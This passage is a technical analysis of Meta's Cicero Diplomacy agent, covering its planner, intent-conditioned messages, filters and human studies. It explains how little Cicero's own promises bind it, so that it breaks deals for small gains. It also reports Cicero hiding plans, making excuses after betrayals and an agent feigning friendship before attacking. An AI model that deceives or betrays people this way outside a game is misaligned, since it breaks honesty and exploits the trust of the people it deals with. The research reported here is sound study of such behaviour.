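Looking ahead can also help a model predict what people will do. Jacob and colleagues tested this in chess, using models that had learned to imitate players of different ratings. Looking ahead raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100, probably because stronger players plan further ahead and a model has to plan as well to predict them. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better. Predicting a capable ally appears to take both knowledge of human habits and some ability to work out what the ally would want.

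### One private conversation at a time

The illustration treated Italy's values as fixed, but what Italy gains from attacking Trieste depends on whether Austria has left an army there, and Austria's best orders depend on Italy's. piKL handles this by going back and forth between the two players' orders, and Cicero runs it for 256 rounds with each of the other players.

In one round with Italy, the planner picks a value of λ and draws a set of orders for each side. The fast network, which doesn't see messages, fills in orders for the other five players. The planner then simulates the turn, and the value function estimates what the resulting board is worth to Austria and to Italy. The planner uses these estimates to update a running average for each option, which changes the probabilities for the next round. After 256 rounds, the planner has a prediction for Italy. It repeats the process for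 every other player.

Running piKL once for all seven players had worked well in no-press Diplomacy. It fails when players talk in private, because it treats the information available to Cicero as common knowledge. If Austria and Italy have secretly agreed to attack Germany, a single calculation would predict Germany's moves as if Germany knew of the agreement. The planner might then drop a good plan because of a predicted defence that the real Germany has no reason to prepare. Running piKL separately for pairs of players means that each conversation affects only the calculation for the two players who had it.

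The other players also talk to each other, so their orders may be coordinated. In the supplement's example, Germany offers to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't determine which of the two they chose, but it can predict that their orders will match if they agreed. Predicting Germany's and France's orders separately would miss this coordination.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each player chooses Ruhr or Munich with equal probability. If they chose independently, their orders would match half the time. The fast network, trained on games in which people could coordinate, predicts that orders like these match 90% of the time. The planner draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions and weights each one by its probability when players coordinate divided by its probability when they act independently. Matching combinations get a weight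 of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With about 500 combinations of each kind, the total weights are about 900 and 100, so matching orders again have a probability of about 90%.

Cicero can therefore prepare for an alliance between two other players without seeing their negotiations. It relies only on a general estimate of which orders tend to go together in similar positions, not on evidence that these two players made a deal.

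### How weakly Cicero's own word binds it

With its 1,000 weighted combinations in hand, the planner chooses Cicero's own orders. It picks the option with the highest total of:

expected value + 0.003 × log(anchor)

The anchor policy here predicts what a human in Cicero's seat would do after the same conversation. If Cicero has promised Italy peace, keeping the peace is likely and attacking is unlikely, so the second term favours keeping the promise. Suppose that the conversation makes keeping the deal 95% likely and breaking it 5% likely. (These numbers are also only an illustration.) The advantage of keeping it is:

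0.003 × [log(0.95) − log(0.05)] = 0.003 × log(19) ≈ 0.009

So Cicero breaks the deal when doing so gains more than about 0.009 in expected score, roughly 6% of what an average player scores. Cicero's games used a scoring system that squares each player's number of supply centres and divides by the total of the squares. Suppose a game is about to end with six players on five centres and one on four. A player with five centres gets 25/166, or 0.15. Taking a centre from another player with five raises that to 36/168, or 0.21. That gain is about seven times the threshold for breaking the deal.

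Even if a much firmer promise in the conversation made the deal 99.9% likely to be kept, the threshold would rise only to about 0.02, because the logarithm grows slowly.

Cicero's planner allows for other players being much more committed to their agreements than Cicero is to its own. The most conventional type of player in its mixture has λ = 0.3. If Italy were this type and the anchor policy rated it 95% likely to keep a deal, the planner would rate betrayal as likely as not only if Italy stood to gain 0.88 from it, which is most of the value of winning the whole game. Other types in the mixture are about as opportunistic as Cicero, but Cicero is always near that end of the range.

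Bakhtin and colleagues chose this difference so that the conversation would inform Cicero's expectations of others while leaving Cicero free to depart from typical human play when that play was poor. The small weight makes Cicero prefer orders that fit its messages when the alternatives are about equally good. The formula doesn't make promises binding, and neither does the anchor policy, which learned from people who sometimes broke theirs. If people often attack after a certain kind of reassuring message, sending that message does little to keep Cicero from attacking.

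### What the value function never saw

The choice of move depends on the value function, which was trained without messages and estimates each player's final score from the board and recent orders. The researchers couldn't learn these estimates from human results alone, because about 100,000 finished games were too few and their outcomes too noisy. They turned to self-play, but having the agents hold conversations in every practice game would have taken a huge amount of computation.

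Instead, they relied on the traces conversation leaves in people's orders. When two players agree on an attack, one orders the move and the other orders the matching support, so a model of both players' orders can learn this pattern without seeing their messages. During self-play, a penalty kept the players' combined orders close to these human patterns. The value function could then learn the value of a position when players can make deals.

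The supplement reports a test of whether this helped. Against six agents that coordinated their orders, an agent averaged 55% with Cicero's value function and 47% with one from earlier work, which was based on the assumption that players act independently. Among agents that did act independently, it scored 22% with Cicero's value function and 26% with the earlier one. Cicero's value function therefore seems to reflect cooperation between players, which lowers the agent's score when they act independently.

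The value function doesn't account for promises, though. Its inputs include recent orders, so it may have learned that players who lose a centre often strike back. But if Austria takes Venice from Italy, the estimate is the same whether or not Austria had promised friendship, as long as the board and recent orders are identical. It therefore leaves out the effect of any extra anger Italy feels at the broken promise.

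Cicero had no model of how its messages would affect its relationships, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered conversation only in terms of what players would do in the current turn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates because betraying its partner would lose it the partner's help in every later round. Cicero's planner accounts for that loss only to the extent that the value function has learned what usually follows such moves. If Cicero breaks a deal with Italy and Italy sends a furious message the next turn, the anchor policy can use the message to predict an attack, but that prediction comes too late to inform the decision to break the deal.

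An expert who reviewed Diplodocus-Low, an agent closely related to Diplodocus-High, noticed a similar weakness. He liked how well it worked with other players but thought it reconsidered its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning one before it had benefited from the cooperation. Diplodocus-Low couldn't send messages, so communication wasn't the cause. Cicero takes the same general approach of replanning each turn, and because it can talk, it has more relationships that it could lose this way.

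### The social knowledge inside the planner

Cicero's planner, which its makers call the "strategic reasoning" module, interprets other players' messages and estimates whether a promise is likely to hold. It also contains knowledge of human conventions and of how other players coordinate in secret. The planner determines which proposals make sense for the particular people in the game, and the language module puts those proposals into words.

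Ablations of Cicero are hard to interpret because its planning and conversation overlap. If Cicero stops sending messages, it can still read them and choose moves that suit a likely ally. Replacing its planner with plain imitation removes its calculation and also some of its ability to resist manipulation.

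## How Cicero turns a plan into a message

Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and plans to enter Bohemia with Italian support. Cicero selects the orders it will discuss, a language model drafts messages about them, and filters reject some of the drafts. The result could be a message inviting Italy to work together so that both can grow.

### Orders as the subject of a message

The planner gives the language model an intent, which is a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders the two players would most likely give if neither wrote anything more. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives an example in which Cicero plays France and the intent has England supporting a French move into Burgundy. The model might then ask England whether it is willing to support that move this turn.

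The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns. It trained first on internet text and then on messages from the human games that also trained the anchor policy. It learned to predict each message from what the writer could see, including the board, recent orders and the writer's conversations with all six other players. It also received the writer's skill rating on a scale of 1 to 5. During play, Cicero always sets this rating to 5 so that the model imitates roughly the best fifth of players.

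A model trained only to imitate human messages would write what a good player might write in Cicero's position, whether or not it suited Cicero's plan. The researchers attached an intent to every training message so the model could learn what people write when they have particular orders in mind. During a game, Cicero supplies the intent from its own plan.

### Working out what people had in mind

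The human players did not record their intents. Their final orders were an imperfect substitute, because the orders could differ from what a message was about if the writer lied or later changed plans.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a conversation in which England offers to support a French army in Belgium. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. Labeling England's first message with its final orders would be wrong, because those orders fit only its second message.

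The researchers trained a separate model to predict players' orders from their conversation, and used its predictions as labels. For each message, they hid all later messages and added two invented lines in which the players tell each other "I've entered those orders." The labelling model then predicted what the two would do if they had just agreed on the contents of the message. When it predicted the recipient's orders, the researchers gave it only the conversation between those two players.

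Lies were harder to deal with. If Russia promises to leave Prussia and stays there, a model trained on the game may learn that such promises mean little. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the researchers used a language model to find likely ones. They gave each turn a "lie score", which was the probability, given what the players had said and done, that one of them would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). They dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

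The name slightly overstates what the score measures. A high score means somebody would probably complain, but that can also happen when a player makes a promise in good faith and later changes his mind, and a lie the victim never notices may score low.

To test the labels, the researchers manually recorded the orders that 194 messages referred to. Each row of this table adds one change to the version in the row above.

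| Labelling model | Predictions that contained the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Built from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Invented agreement added to each conversation | 93% |
| Trained only on the truthful subset | 97% |

Removing the suspicious turns accounts for the last four points, or about eight of the 194 messages.

### The lies stayed in the training data

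The truthful subset trained the labelling model. The model that writes Cicero's messages learned from a wider set, which Brown and colleagues describe as all 12.9 million messages except 20,563 kept for validation, and they mention no honesty filter on it. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, spoke of the density of human lying in the training data. Outsiders can't inspect the messages themselves. Meta released the code and made the trained models available, but the human games are not included, according to the code's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*.

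The labels can turn a lie into an example of honest speech. The labelling model receives Russia's false promise to leave Prussia, followed by the invented agreement, and predicts that the army will leave. From this example, the message-writing model learns to associate the promise with a plan to leave, even though Russia planned to stay.

This works only if the label matches what the message says. If a message promises that Russia will leave, but the labelling model predicts from the board that Russia will stay, the message-writing model learns to produce promises to leave when the plan is to stay. The 97% result suggests that labels usually match the message, but the test wasn't specifically about lies, where the message and the board are most likely to imply different moves.

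In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, the research team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said the message-writing model was trained to produce messages that "honestly correspond to the intents". That fairly describes the labels' purpose, but it doesn't mean the people the model imitated were honest.

### Choosing whom to approach and what to ask

Cicero makes most of its decisions about whether to write to another player using a model trained on when people send messages. That model doesn't take Cicero's plan as input, so the researchers added two rules to compensate. In the first two years of the game, Cicero tries to write to every player each turn. After that, it tries to write to any player with whom its initial plan involves support, transport by sea or a joint attack. The second rule applied to at least one player on about two-thirds of the later turns, so the plan often determined whom Cicero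 approached.

Cicero then chooses the intent. For its own actions, it uses the one set of orders it currently plans to submit. Bakhtin and colleagues say this makes Cicero as honest and as easy to coordinate with as possible, but it can also reveal plans that the recipient could exploit. The model also has few examples of what to write when the intent is hostile, because people seldom announce an attack to the victim.

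Cicero selects the orders for Italy that would be best for Cicero, among those that pass two plausibility tests. One test uses piKL's prediction of what Italy will do, and the other uses a model of human conversation that predicts the orders a person would write about next. To pass a test, a set of orders must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely set.

The table shows how this might work for the Bohemia request. All the numbers are invented, and Italy's remaining options are left out.

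| Italy's orders | Chance that Italy plays them | Chance that a person would write about them | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Austria into Bohemia | 30% | 40% | 0.18 |
| Stay in Tyrolia | 40% | 35% | 0.15 |
| Move into Trieste | 25% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Move to Piedmont, leaving Venice open | 1% | 5% | 0.20 |

The highest probability in each column is 40%, so the cutoff in each is 4%. Austria would gain most if Italy left Venice open, but Italy is too unlikely to do it. The move into Trieste is plausible for Italy, but an Austrian player would not normally bring it up. Of the two options left, support into Bohemia is worth more to Austria, so Cicero asks for that. If no option had passed both tests, Cicero would have used the one with the highest probability under the model of human conversation.

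When Cicero chooses a move to suggest, the other player's interests count only through its prediction of what that player will do, and it can suggest a move the player is fairly unlikely to make. This rule is looser than MetaAI_Official's description of the planner as finding "mutually beneficial moves to suggest to other players". Unlike the contract-making agents built by Kramár and colleagues, Cicero doesn't multiply the two sides' gains, so it will ask for a lopsided favour if the other player seems just likely enough to agree.

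The intent also contains orders for the following turn, because players often discuss what comes next. Cicero gets these orders by giving the current ones to the model of human conversation and taking the most likely continuation, rather than by planning them. Brown and colleagues explain that this saves time, and that careful planning matters less when the next position is so uncertain.

### Do intents make better messages?

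The researchers compared the full message-writing model with two weaker versions. Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from all three in 126 situations.

| What the model saw | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game information | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, game information and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

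Giving the model the state of the game prevented the most nonsense about the board. Adding the intent did more to keep messages consistent with the plan, cutting the share of inconsistent messages from 17% to 7%. It also raised the number of notably good messages from 37 to 47 out of 126.

Both judges had co-written the Cicero paper, and they had picked the situations because they found them interesting. They knew a machine had written the messages, but not which version had written each one. They rated how good the messages were, so the ratings can't show whether intents made other players more likely to agree.

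Even when the model generated messages without the intent, 83% of them fitted the plan. Much of the plan was probably clear from the conversation and the board, and a vague message rarely contradicts a plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues also show how the model's messages change with its intent in the same position. When England plans to land an army in Belgium with French and German help, it asks both countries for support, but when it plans to help France into Belgium, it offers France its support.

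### Screening out nonsense

Cicero sent about 130 messages a game, and a single absurd one could lose it an ally, so most of the filtering is meant to catch messages that don't make sense. Sixteen classifiers do this. The researchers trained them to tell real human messages from damaged ones. To make the damaged messages, they swapped place names, deleted earlier messages so that a reply no longer followed, and had weaker models rewrite numbers, negations and explanations. If any one classifier rates a draft as likely enough to be nonsense, Cicero discards it.

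In a test on 362 messages, 96 of them nonsense, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense but also rejected many good messages. On the larger set that the researchers used to adjust the classifiers, 348 of 1,448 messages were nonsense. The classifiers caught 90% of these but flagged 63% of all the messages, so they rejected more than half of the sensible ones. This is tolerable because the model can write another draft. At that rate, it needed an average of 2.7 attempts to get a message past the classifiers.

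A filter like this could leave Cicero sending little except "ok", since short messages contain few mistakes. Brown and colleagues checked for this and found that the typical message became 7% shorter after filtering. Among messages of at least 30 characters, the difference was under 2%. Simpler rules also remove repeated messages, insults and strings of very short replies. Others block about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the model often invented facts about its personal life and past games. Blocking them probably also removes some of the small talk through which people get to know an ally.

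### Checking the message against the plan

The language model sometimes writes messages that contradict its intent. For example, Austria may be planning to enter Bohemia when the model writes that the Vienna army is going to Galicia. To catch such drafts, Cicero uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. Cicero rejects a draft if adding it to the conversation lowers the predicted probability of Austria's planned orders by more than half a percentage point. It would presumably reject the draft about Galicia and accept a request for support into Bohemia.

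The evidence for this filter is limited. Experts examined 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero and found only 20 that contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the other 993 (24%). With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The researchers also chose the margin using these same messages, so the filter may do worse on new ones.

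In the games against people, this filter rejected about 19% of drafts. It checks drafts only against what Cicero itself is about to do, so a draft can still pass if it misstates the orders that the intent gives Italy. A Diplomacy expert reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself and thought most of the messages rejected in them weren't clear contradictions. He called many of them "generic waffle" and thought the conversation was better without them.

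### Persuasion by calculation

A draft can make sense and match the plan but still be bad to send. For example, Cicero, playing Austria, might ask for support into Bohemia and reveal that Trieste will be empty. The last filter estimates how much each draft would help or hurt Cicero by changing what the recipient does.

The language model first writes eight drafts. For each one, Cicero:

1. adds the draft to the conversation as though it had sent it;
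2. recalculates the anchor policy, the prediction of what people usually do after such a conversation;
3. runs piKL again to predict what Italy would do, given both the conversation and its own interests;
4. calculates the expected score from playing its planned orders against that prediction.

The three possible drafts below use Austria's expected scores from the earlier example. The probabilities are again invented, and Italy has only three options this time.

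| Draft to Italy | Italy supports | Italy stays | Italy takes Trieste | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for support into Bohemia and says that both will grow | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.158 |
| Wishes Italy luck | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0.144 |
| Asks for support and mentions that Trieste will be empty | 35% | 25% | 40% | 0.137 |

The third draft wins a little more support than the second but does worse overall, because it also invites an attack.

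Cicero uses these scores only when the choice of message seems to matter, and the researchers set the threshold so that this happens about 15% of the time. The scores of the best and worst drafts have to differ by at least 0.007, around 5% of an average player's score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. Cicero then drops the worst three drafts and picks one of the other five at random. In the example, Cicero would probably drop the draft about Trieste, but it might still wish Italy luck instead of asking for help. Brown and colleagues preferred this cautious approach to always sending the top draft because it prevented the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much.

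The persuasion here comes from the planner. If persuasion means getting another player to do something he had not planned, the filter estimates it directly, as the change in Italy's predicted orders. The language model writes the drafts without estimating this change. Wording can still affect the score, because the anchor policy takes the whole draft as input. If friendly requests tended to come before support in the human games, a friendly draft will score higher than a curt one.

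The filter may overrate friendly messages because, in human games, such messages often come from players who are already cooperating. Russia's false thanks misled the imitation model for the same reason. Brown and colleagues claim only that running piKL afterwards partly solves this problem.

To test the filter, the researchers showed Diplomacy experts pairs of drafts from 127 situations, one the filter had kept and one it had rejected. When the experts had a preference, they chose the kept draft 62% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison measured only the experts' preferences, not whether real recipients changed their orders as the planner predicted.

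### What an intent leaves out

An intent contains only orders. When Austria writes to Italy about Bohemia, the intent specifies an Austrian move and an Italian support order. The invitation to work together and the argument that both will grow come from the language model, which has learned that people say such things when they ask for support. The planner can't specify which argument to make, although the value filter may reject a badly chosen one.

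Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limits Cicero's control over explanations, questions and what it reveals, though the language model does produce all of these. In one test game, Cicero was playing France and told Turkey, played by one of the researchers, that it needed Tunis. Turkey wanted Tunis too and dismissed the alternatives, Serbia and Rome, as impossible targets. Cicero replied with specific fleet moves that would let Turkey take Rome in the fall, and Turkey gave way. Intents are good at expressing specific moves like these. But the planner had no way to make the language model ask why Turkey wanted Tunis so badly, even if that had been the best approach.

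Cicero's plan can't specify a message's tone. Cicero may sound apologetic after an attack because people often do, but it hasn't calculated that an apology will help.

A more serious gap is that the intent can't mark an order as secret, although much of Diplomacy consists of telling different things to different people. In another of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, England plans to land an army in Norway and send a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. The model's message to Germany mentions both moves. Its message to Russia is only a question about whether Russia would mind an army in Norway, and the wording is identical to that of a message generated under a different intent without the Barents move. Leaving out the fleet is sensible, but the omission has to come from the language model's imitation of people or from a filter that rejects more revealing drafts.

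The researchers considered richer intents, including ones that would set a tone, focus on some of the orders or cover other players' moves. They decided against these because they would be harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the language model combinations unlike anything in its training.

An intent also covers little of a long-term plan. In a second test game, Italy asks Cicero, playing Austria, whether it should attack Turkey or head west. Cicero recommends a well-known attack on Turkey called the Lepanto, saying that Turkey has committed itself against Russia. Italy likes the idea and says it will need Austria's help the following year. Human allies talk this way, and the exchange may well bring Italy into the alliance. But the intent extends only to the next turn on which units move, and Cicero bases even those later orders on what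 human players usually do. It has not worked out whether the attack would benefit either of them, or whether it would still choose to help the following year.

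## What changes when the talking or the planning is taken away

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 different people. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, Cicero came second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

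The league results show that Cicero played well with people, but not which ability was responsible. Every opponent faced the complete system, so a strong planner may have made up for mediocre conversation, or the other way round. Speed may also have helped. Players had five minutes per turn to negotiate with six others. A person has to write to one player at a time, but the researchers gave each of Cicero's conversations its own machine, so it could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds.

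### What one turn of talking changed

Bakhtin and colleagues worked out what Cicero would have ordered at the start of each turn in the league games, before anyone had written to it that turn. They did the same for Diplodocus-High, a strong no-press agent that ignores messages. They then compared the support between players in these hypothetical orders with the support in the real ones. The table gives averages per game, and its last two columns count support both given and received.

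| Whose orders | Supports given to other players | Supports that changed the result | Supports for a move that the other side really made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, final orders | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before talking that turn | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Diplodocus-High would have offered the most support, but less of it would have matched the other players' moves. A good planner can calculate from the board that supporting Austria into Bohemia would be useful, but it needs the conversation to predict whether Austria will move there this turn.

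Talking during a turn gained Cicero about one extra matching support every two games. Even one supported attack can capture a centre, and the comparison leaves out the effects of earlier conversations. It also doesn't separate listening from persuading. Cicero may have talked Italy into a move, or Italy may have announced the move and Cicero adjusted its orders to fit.

People matched their supports more often than Cicero did, even though they scored less than half as much. Cicero probably also had more units for more of the game, which gave it more chances to cooperate. Its advantage over people must therefore have come largely from something other than closer cooperation, probably better moves.

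### Partners that reward chatter

The researchers also removed parts of Cicero and tested the weakened versions in simulated games. In each game, one agent of one kind played against six of another, and each pairing played 280 games. Some opponents were full Ciceros, and others were imitation agents, which choose both their orders and the subjects of their messages by copying what strong human players tend to do.

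| The lone agent | Score among six imitation agents | Score among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero that sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
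| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending about four times as many messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Imitation agent that sends no messages | 1.1% | not tested |

When the researchers stopped Cicero from talking with the other players in games against imitation agents, its score fell by two-thirds, to below the 14.3% that an ordinary imitation agent would get in the same seat.

The content of the messages made no visible difference, however. Cicero scored slightly higher without the intents and filters that improve its messages, apparently because more messages got through. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the number of messages an agent sent almost perfectly predicted its score in games with imitation agents. The imitation agents had learned from human games that frequent, friendly messages usually come from allies, so another agent could win their cooperation just by writing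 to them often. Human players would presumably notice if most of those messages made no sense.

These games come close to the four-way comparison needed to tell whether planning and social skill multiply. Conversation raised Cicero's score by 21 points (from 10.8% to 32.0%) and the imitation agent's by 13 points (from 1.1% to 14.3%). This result lies between simple addition, which predicts equal gains, and multiplication, which predicts that both scores rise by the same factor. Cicero's score tripled, while the imitation agent's rose by a factor of 13. The comparison is slightly uneven because the silent Cicero ignored incoming messages, while the silent imitation agent could still read them. It also covers only partners that anyone could win over by writing a lot.

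Planning mattered more than conversation when Cicero played against other Ciceros, but conversation mattered much more against imitation agents, which write much like people but don't look ahead. Against other Ciceros, replacing the value function with a weaker one lowered Cicero's score by 6.1 points, while cutting off conversation lowered it by 3.8. The imitation agent scored only 4.5%, and quadrupling its messages barely helped. Against imitation agents, the weaker value function lowered Cicero's score by 6.2 points, while losing conversation lowered it by 21.2.

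Bakhtin and colleagues say that talking more to a Cicero has a negligible effect, which fits the small rise from 14.3% to 15.7%. But the agent that neither wrote nor read messages scored about a quarter lower, far more than chance would explain in 280 games, so some conversation, or at least reading messages, seems to help even among Ciceros.

### Sixty games of random messages

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested conversation between Ciceros more directly. They ran 180 games in which all seven players were Ciceros. In each game, three randomly chosen players could send messages and the other four were silent. The three talkers in a game all had the same kind of messages, with 60 games for each kind:

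- ordinary Cicero messages;
- only those messages that dealt with game actions, such as moves and support;
- random messages copied from old Diplomacy games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year.

To pick out the messages about actions, the researchers trained a program to translate English into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation that records who proposes to do what. They then used regression to estimate the separate effects of the kind of message and the player's assigned country on the player's final number of supply centres.

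Messages restricted to game actions worked best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's communication plays no clear role in how often it wins.

The estimate of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The average player holds just under five centres when all 34 are taken, so the true benefit could be nearly a fifth of that, or nothing. The comparison with France shows that the benefit is small relative to the effect of which country a player is assigned. These games don't measure the effect of planning, because every player had the same planner.

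Random messages are also an odd baseline, because they could have done harm by confusing the recipient's predictions or some good by sounding friendly. The 0.2 is the gain from sensible messages over random ones, and the gain over silence could be larger or smaller. Each talker also had only two other talkers to negotiate with, instead of the six in a normal game.

The most important factor may be that the planners were identical. If Austria and Italy use the same networks to judge a position, each can often work out what the other will do without asking. Two people, or a person and a program, can't rely on this. The researchers' games with people also showed that Cicero is hard to talk out of a plan, so messages are unlikely to change what happens when every recipient is a Cicero.

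### Twenty-four games against people

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Ciceros in the remaining seats. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. The players had ten minutes per turn, twice as long as in the league, and knew beforehand that they would face a bot.

Ciceros won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. They also had the advantage of playing among copies of themselves, which mattered a great deal in the no-press tests of DORA.

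The gap between people and Cicero varied widely by country. People finished with an average of 3.9 centres as Italy, compared with Cicero's 4.1, but only 1.0 as Austria, compared with Cicero's 7.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people do relatively well with countries that have to coordinate fleets and armies carefully. Austria needs its neighbours' goodwill, so a person playing Austria surrounded by Ciceros may have lost because of failed alliances as well as weak moves. People played only 69 seats across the seven countries, so chance could explain some of these differences.

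Before negotiation began, the players had to enter the orders they were planning, so the researchers could see whether a conversation changed them. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient's first orders left it out and the final orders included it. For Cicero, the researchers used the orders it had planned internally. They found broken commitments by comparing the moves a player committed to in messages with that player's final orders. Human players also marked each message they received as true or a lie.

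| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that changed the recipient's orders | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 10.9% | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% | not recorded |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% | not recorded |

### Why people were more persuasive

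People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but people were almost twice as successful at changing another person's orders. This is the most direct evidence that Cicero is the weaker persuader. The program that detected persuasion found 72% of the real cases, and about 81% of the cases it flagged were real.

But the figures don't show that Cicero's wording was to blame. Cicero's planner can choose one-sided requests, while a person may be more careful to offer something in return. A one-sided request can fail because of the planner's choice, however well Cicero phrases it. Players may also have turned down good proposals because they suspected that a bot had sent them.

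The measure also leaves out much of what keeps an alliance together. Suppose Italy plans to support Austria but has doubts, and a reassuring message settles them. Italy's orders don't change, so this doesn't count as persuasion, although the alliance might have ended without the message. The measure can also count persuasion that didn't happen, when Italy changes its orders for its own reasons and happens to choose what Austria suggested.

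Cicero's suggestions sometimes worked, even on people who had been warned about Cicero. If 8% of its 6,960 messages to people contained suggestions and 10.9% of those succeeded, it changed a player's orders about 60 times over the 24 games.

### Who broke more promises

People broke commitments up to twice as often as Cicero per message, but only slightly more often per player, because Cicero wrote almost twice as many messages. Each Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, and each person about 107. The detector flagged 130 of the Ciceros' messages, or 1.3 per Cicero per game, and 98 of the people's, or 1.4 per person. Whether Cicero was more reliable depends on whether its extra messages count in its favour.

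About half of the messages the detector flagged as broken commitments were also false alarms. In a sample of 4,792 messages that experts checked, it flagged 39, of which 20 were real broken commitments, and it missed another eight. Some of the false alarms came from misreading English. In one example, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia if its unit there was dislodged, and the program recorded a promise to move to Serbia. If such misreadings are more common with human writing than with Cicero's, the detector would exaggerate how often people break their word. It could also miss betrayals, because it recognised only promises about particular moves. For example, it recorded no promise when a human playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Turkey but deceived it.

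People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, despite its record. Their suspicions were unreliable. In messages between people, senders marked 45 as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five messages were both marked and suspected. The 14.4% figure therefore probably reflects distrust of bots more than Cicero's honesty.

People also lied more to Cicero. They marked 5.3% of their messages to Ciceros as lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 messages), so lies to Cicero were a bit less than three times as common. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages that people sent, which makes lies to Cicero look six times as common because people sent Ciceros more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. The researchers think players lied more to Cicero because they believed it doesn't hold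 grudges, which is roughly true of its planner.

Cicero passed for human in the league, but here people were looking for a bot. Wongkamjan and colleagues report an F-score, which combines the share of Ciceros a player identified with the share of his accusations that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game, where 1 would be perfect. However, around four of a player's six opponents were Ciceros, so someone who accused everybody would also have scored about 0.8, if the researchers calculated the score in the usual way. Whether or not they could name every bot, the players clearly felt a difference. In a survey with 42 responses, about half the answers disagreed that the player had been able to make plans with the AIs, while under a third disagreed when the statement was about other players.

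### Does Cicero rely on strategy?

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy and hasn't mastered communication. Co-author Jonathan May went further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), calling Cicero's messages "garbage" that don't reflect what it is doing. His claim that the messages don't reflect Cicero's actions goes too far, since his own team found few broken commitments and earlier expert ratings of the messages also contradict it.

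The evidence better supports the milder conclusion, that Cicero's success did not depend on being persuasive. Cicero kept winning against people who distrusted it, lied to it more than to each other and mostly ignored its suggestions. An agent that relied on persuasion should have done badly against them. The league results also support this conclusion, since Cicero scored twice as much as people who coordinated their moves better than it did.

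The evidence does not show that Cicero could win without talking. Wongkamjan and colleagues never tested a silent or restricted Cicero against people and never weakened its planner. Cicero could also be less persuasive than a good human player and still persuade people. If they believed it half as often, it would still get some of the support it needs, and because it chooses its moves well, it might need less support than a person does.

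Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, remembers its conversation as useful. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, he says that Cicero often went quiet before a move an ally would dislike and made an excuse on the following turn. He says the ally often accepted the excuse and went on cooperating, as long as Cicero didn't repeat the trick. This is one insider's memory, with no count of how often the excuses worked. But the persuasion measure would miss this kind of repair to an alliance, because the ally carries on as before.

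Zijlstra also describes playing Austria in a game without messages, with Diplodocus as Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players normally take as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly gave his units support that had no tactical use. Zijlstra read this as an offer to work together and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack. Whatever produced those orders, he responded to them as he might have to a friendly message. So a silent agent that does well may not have done so by planning alone.

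### Later tests

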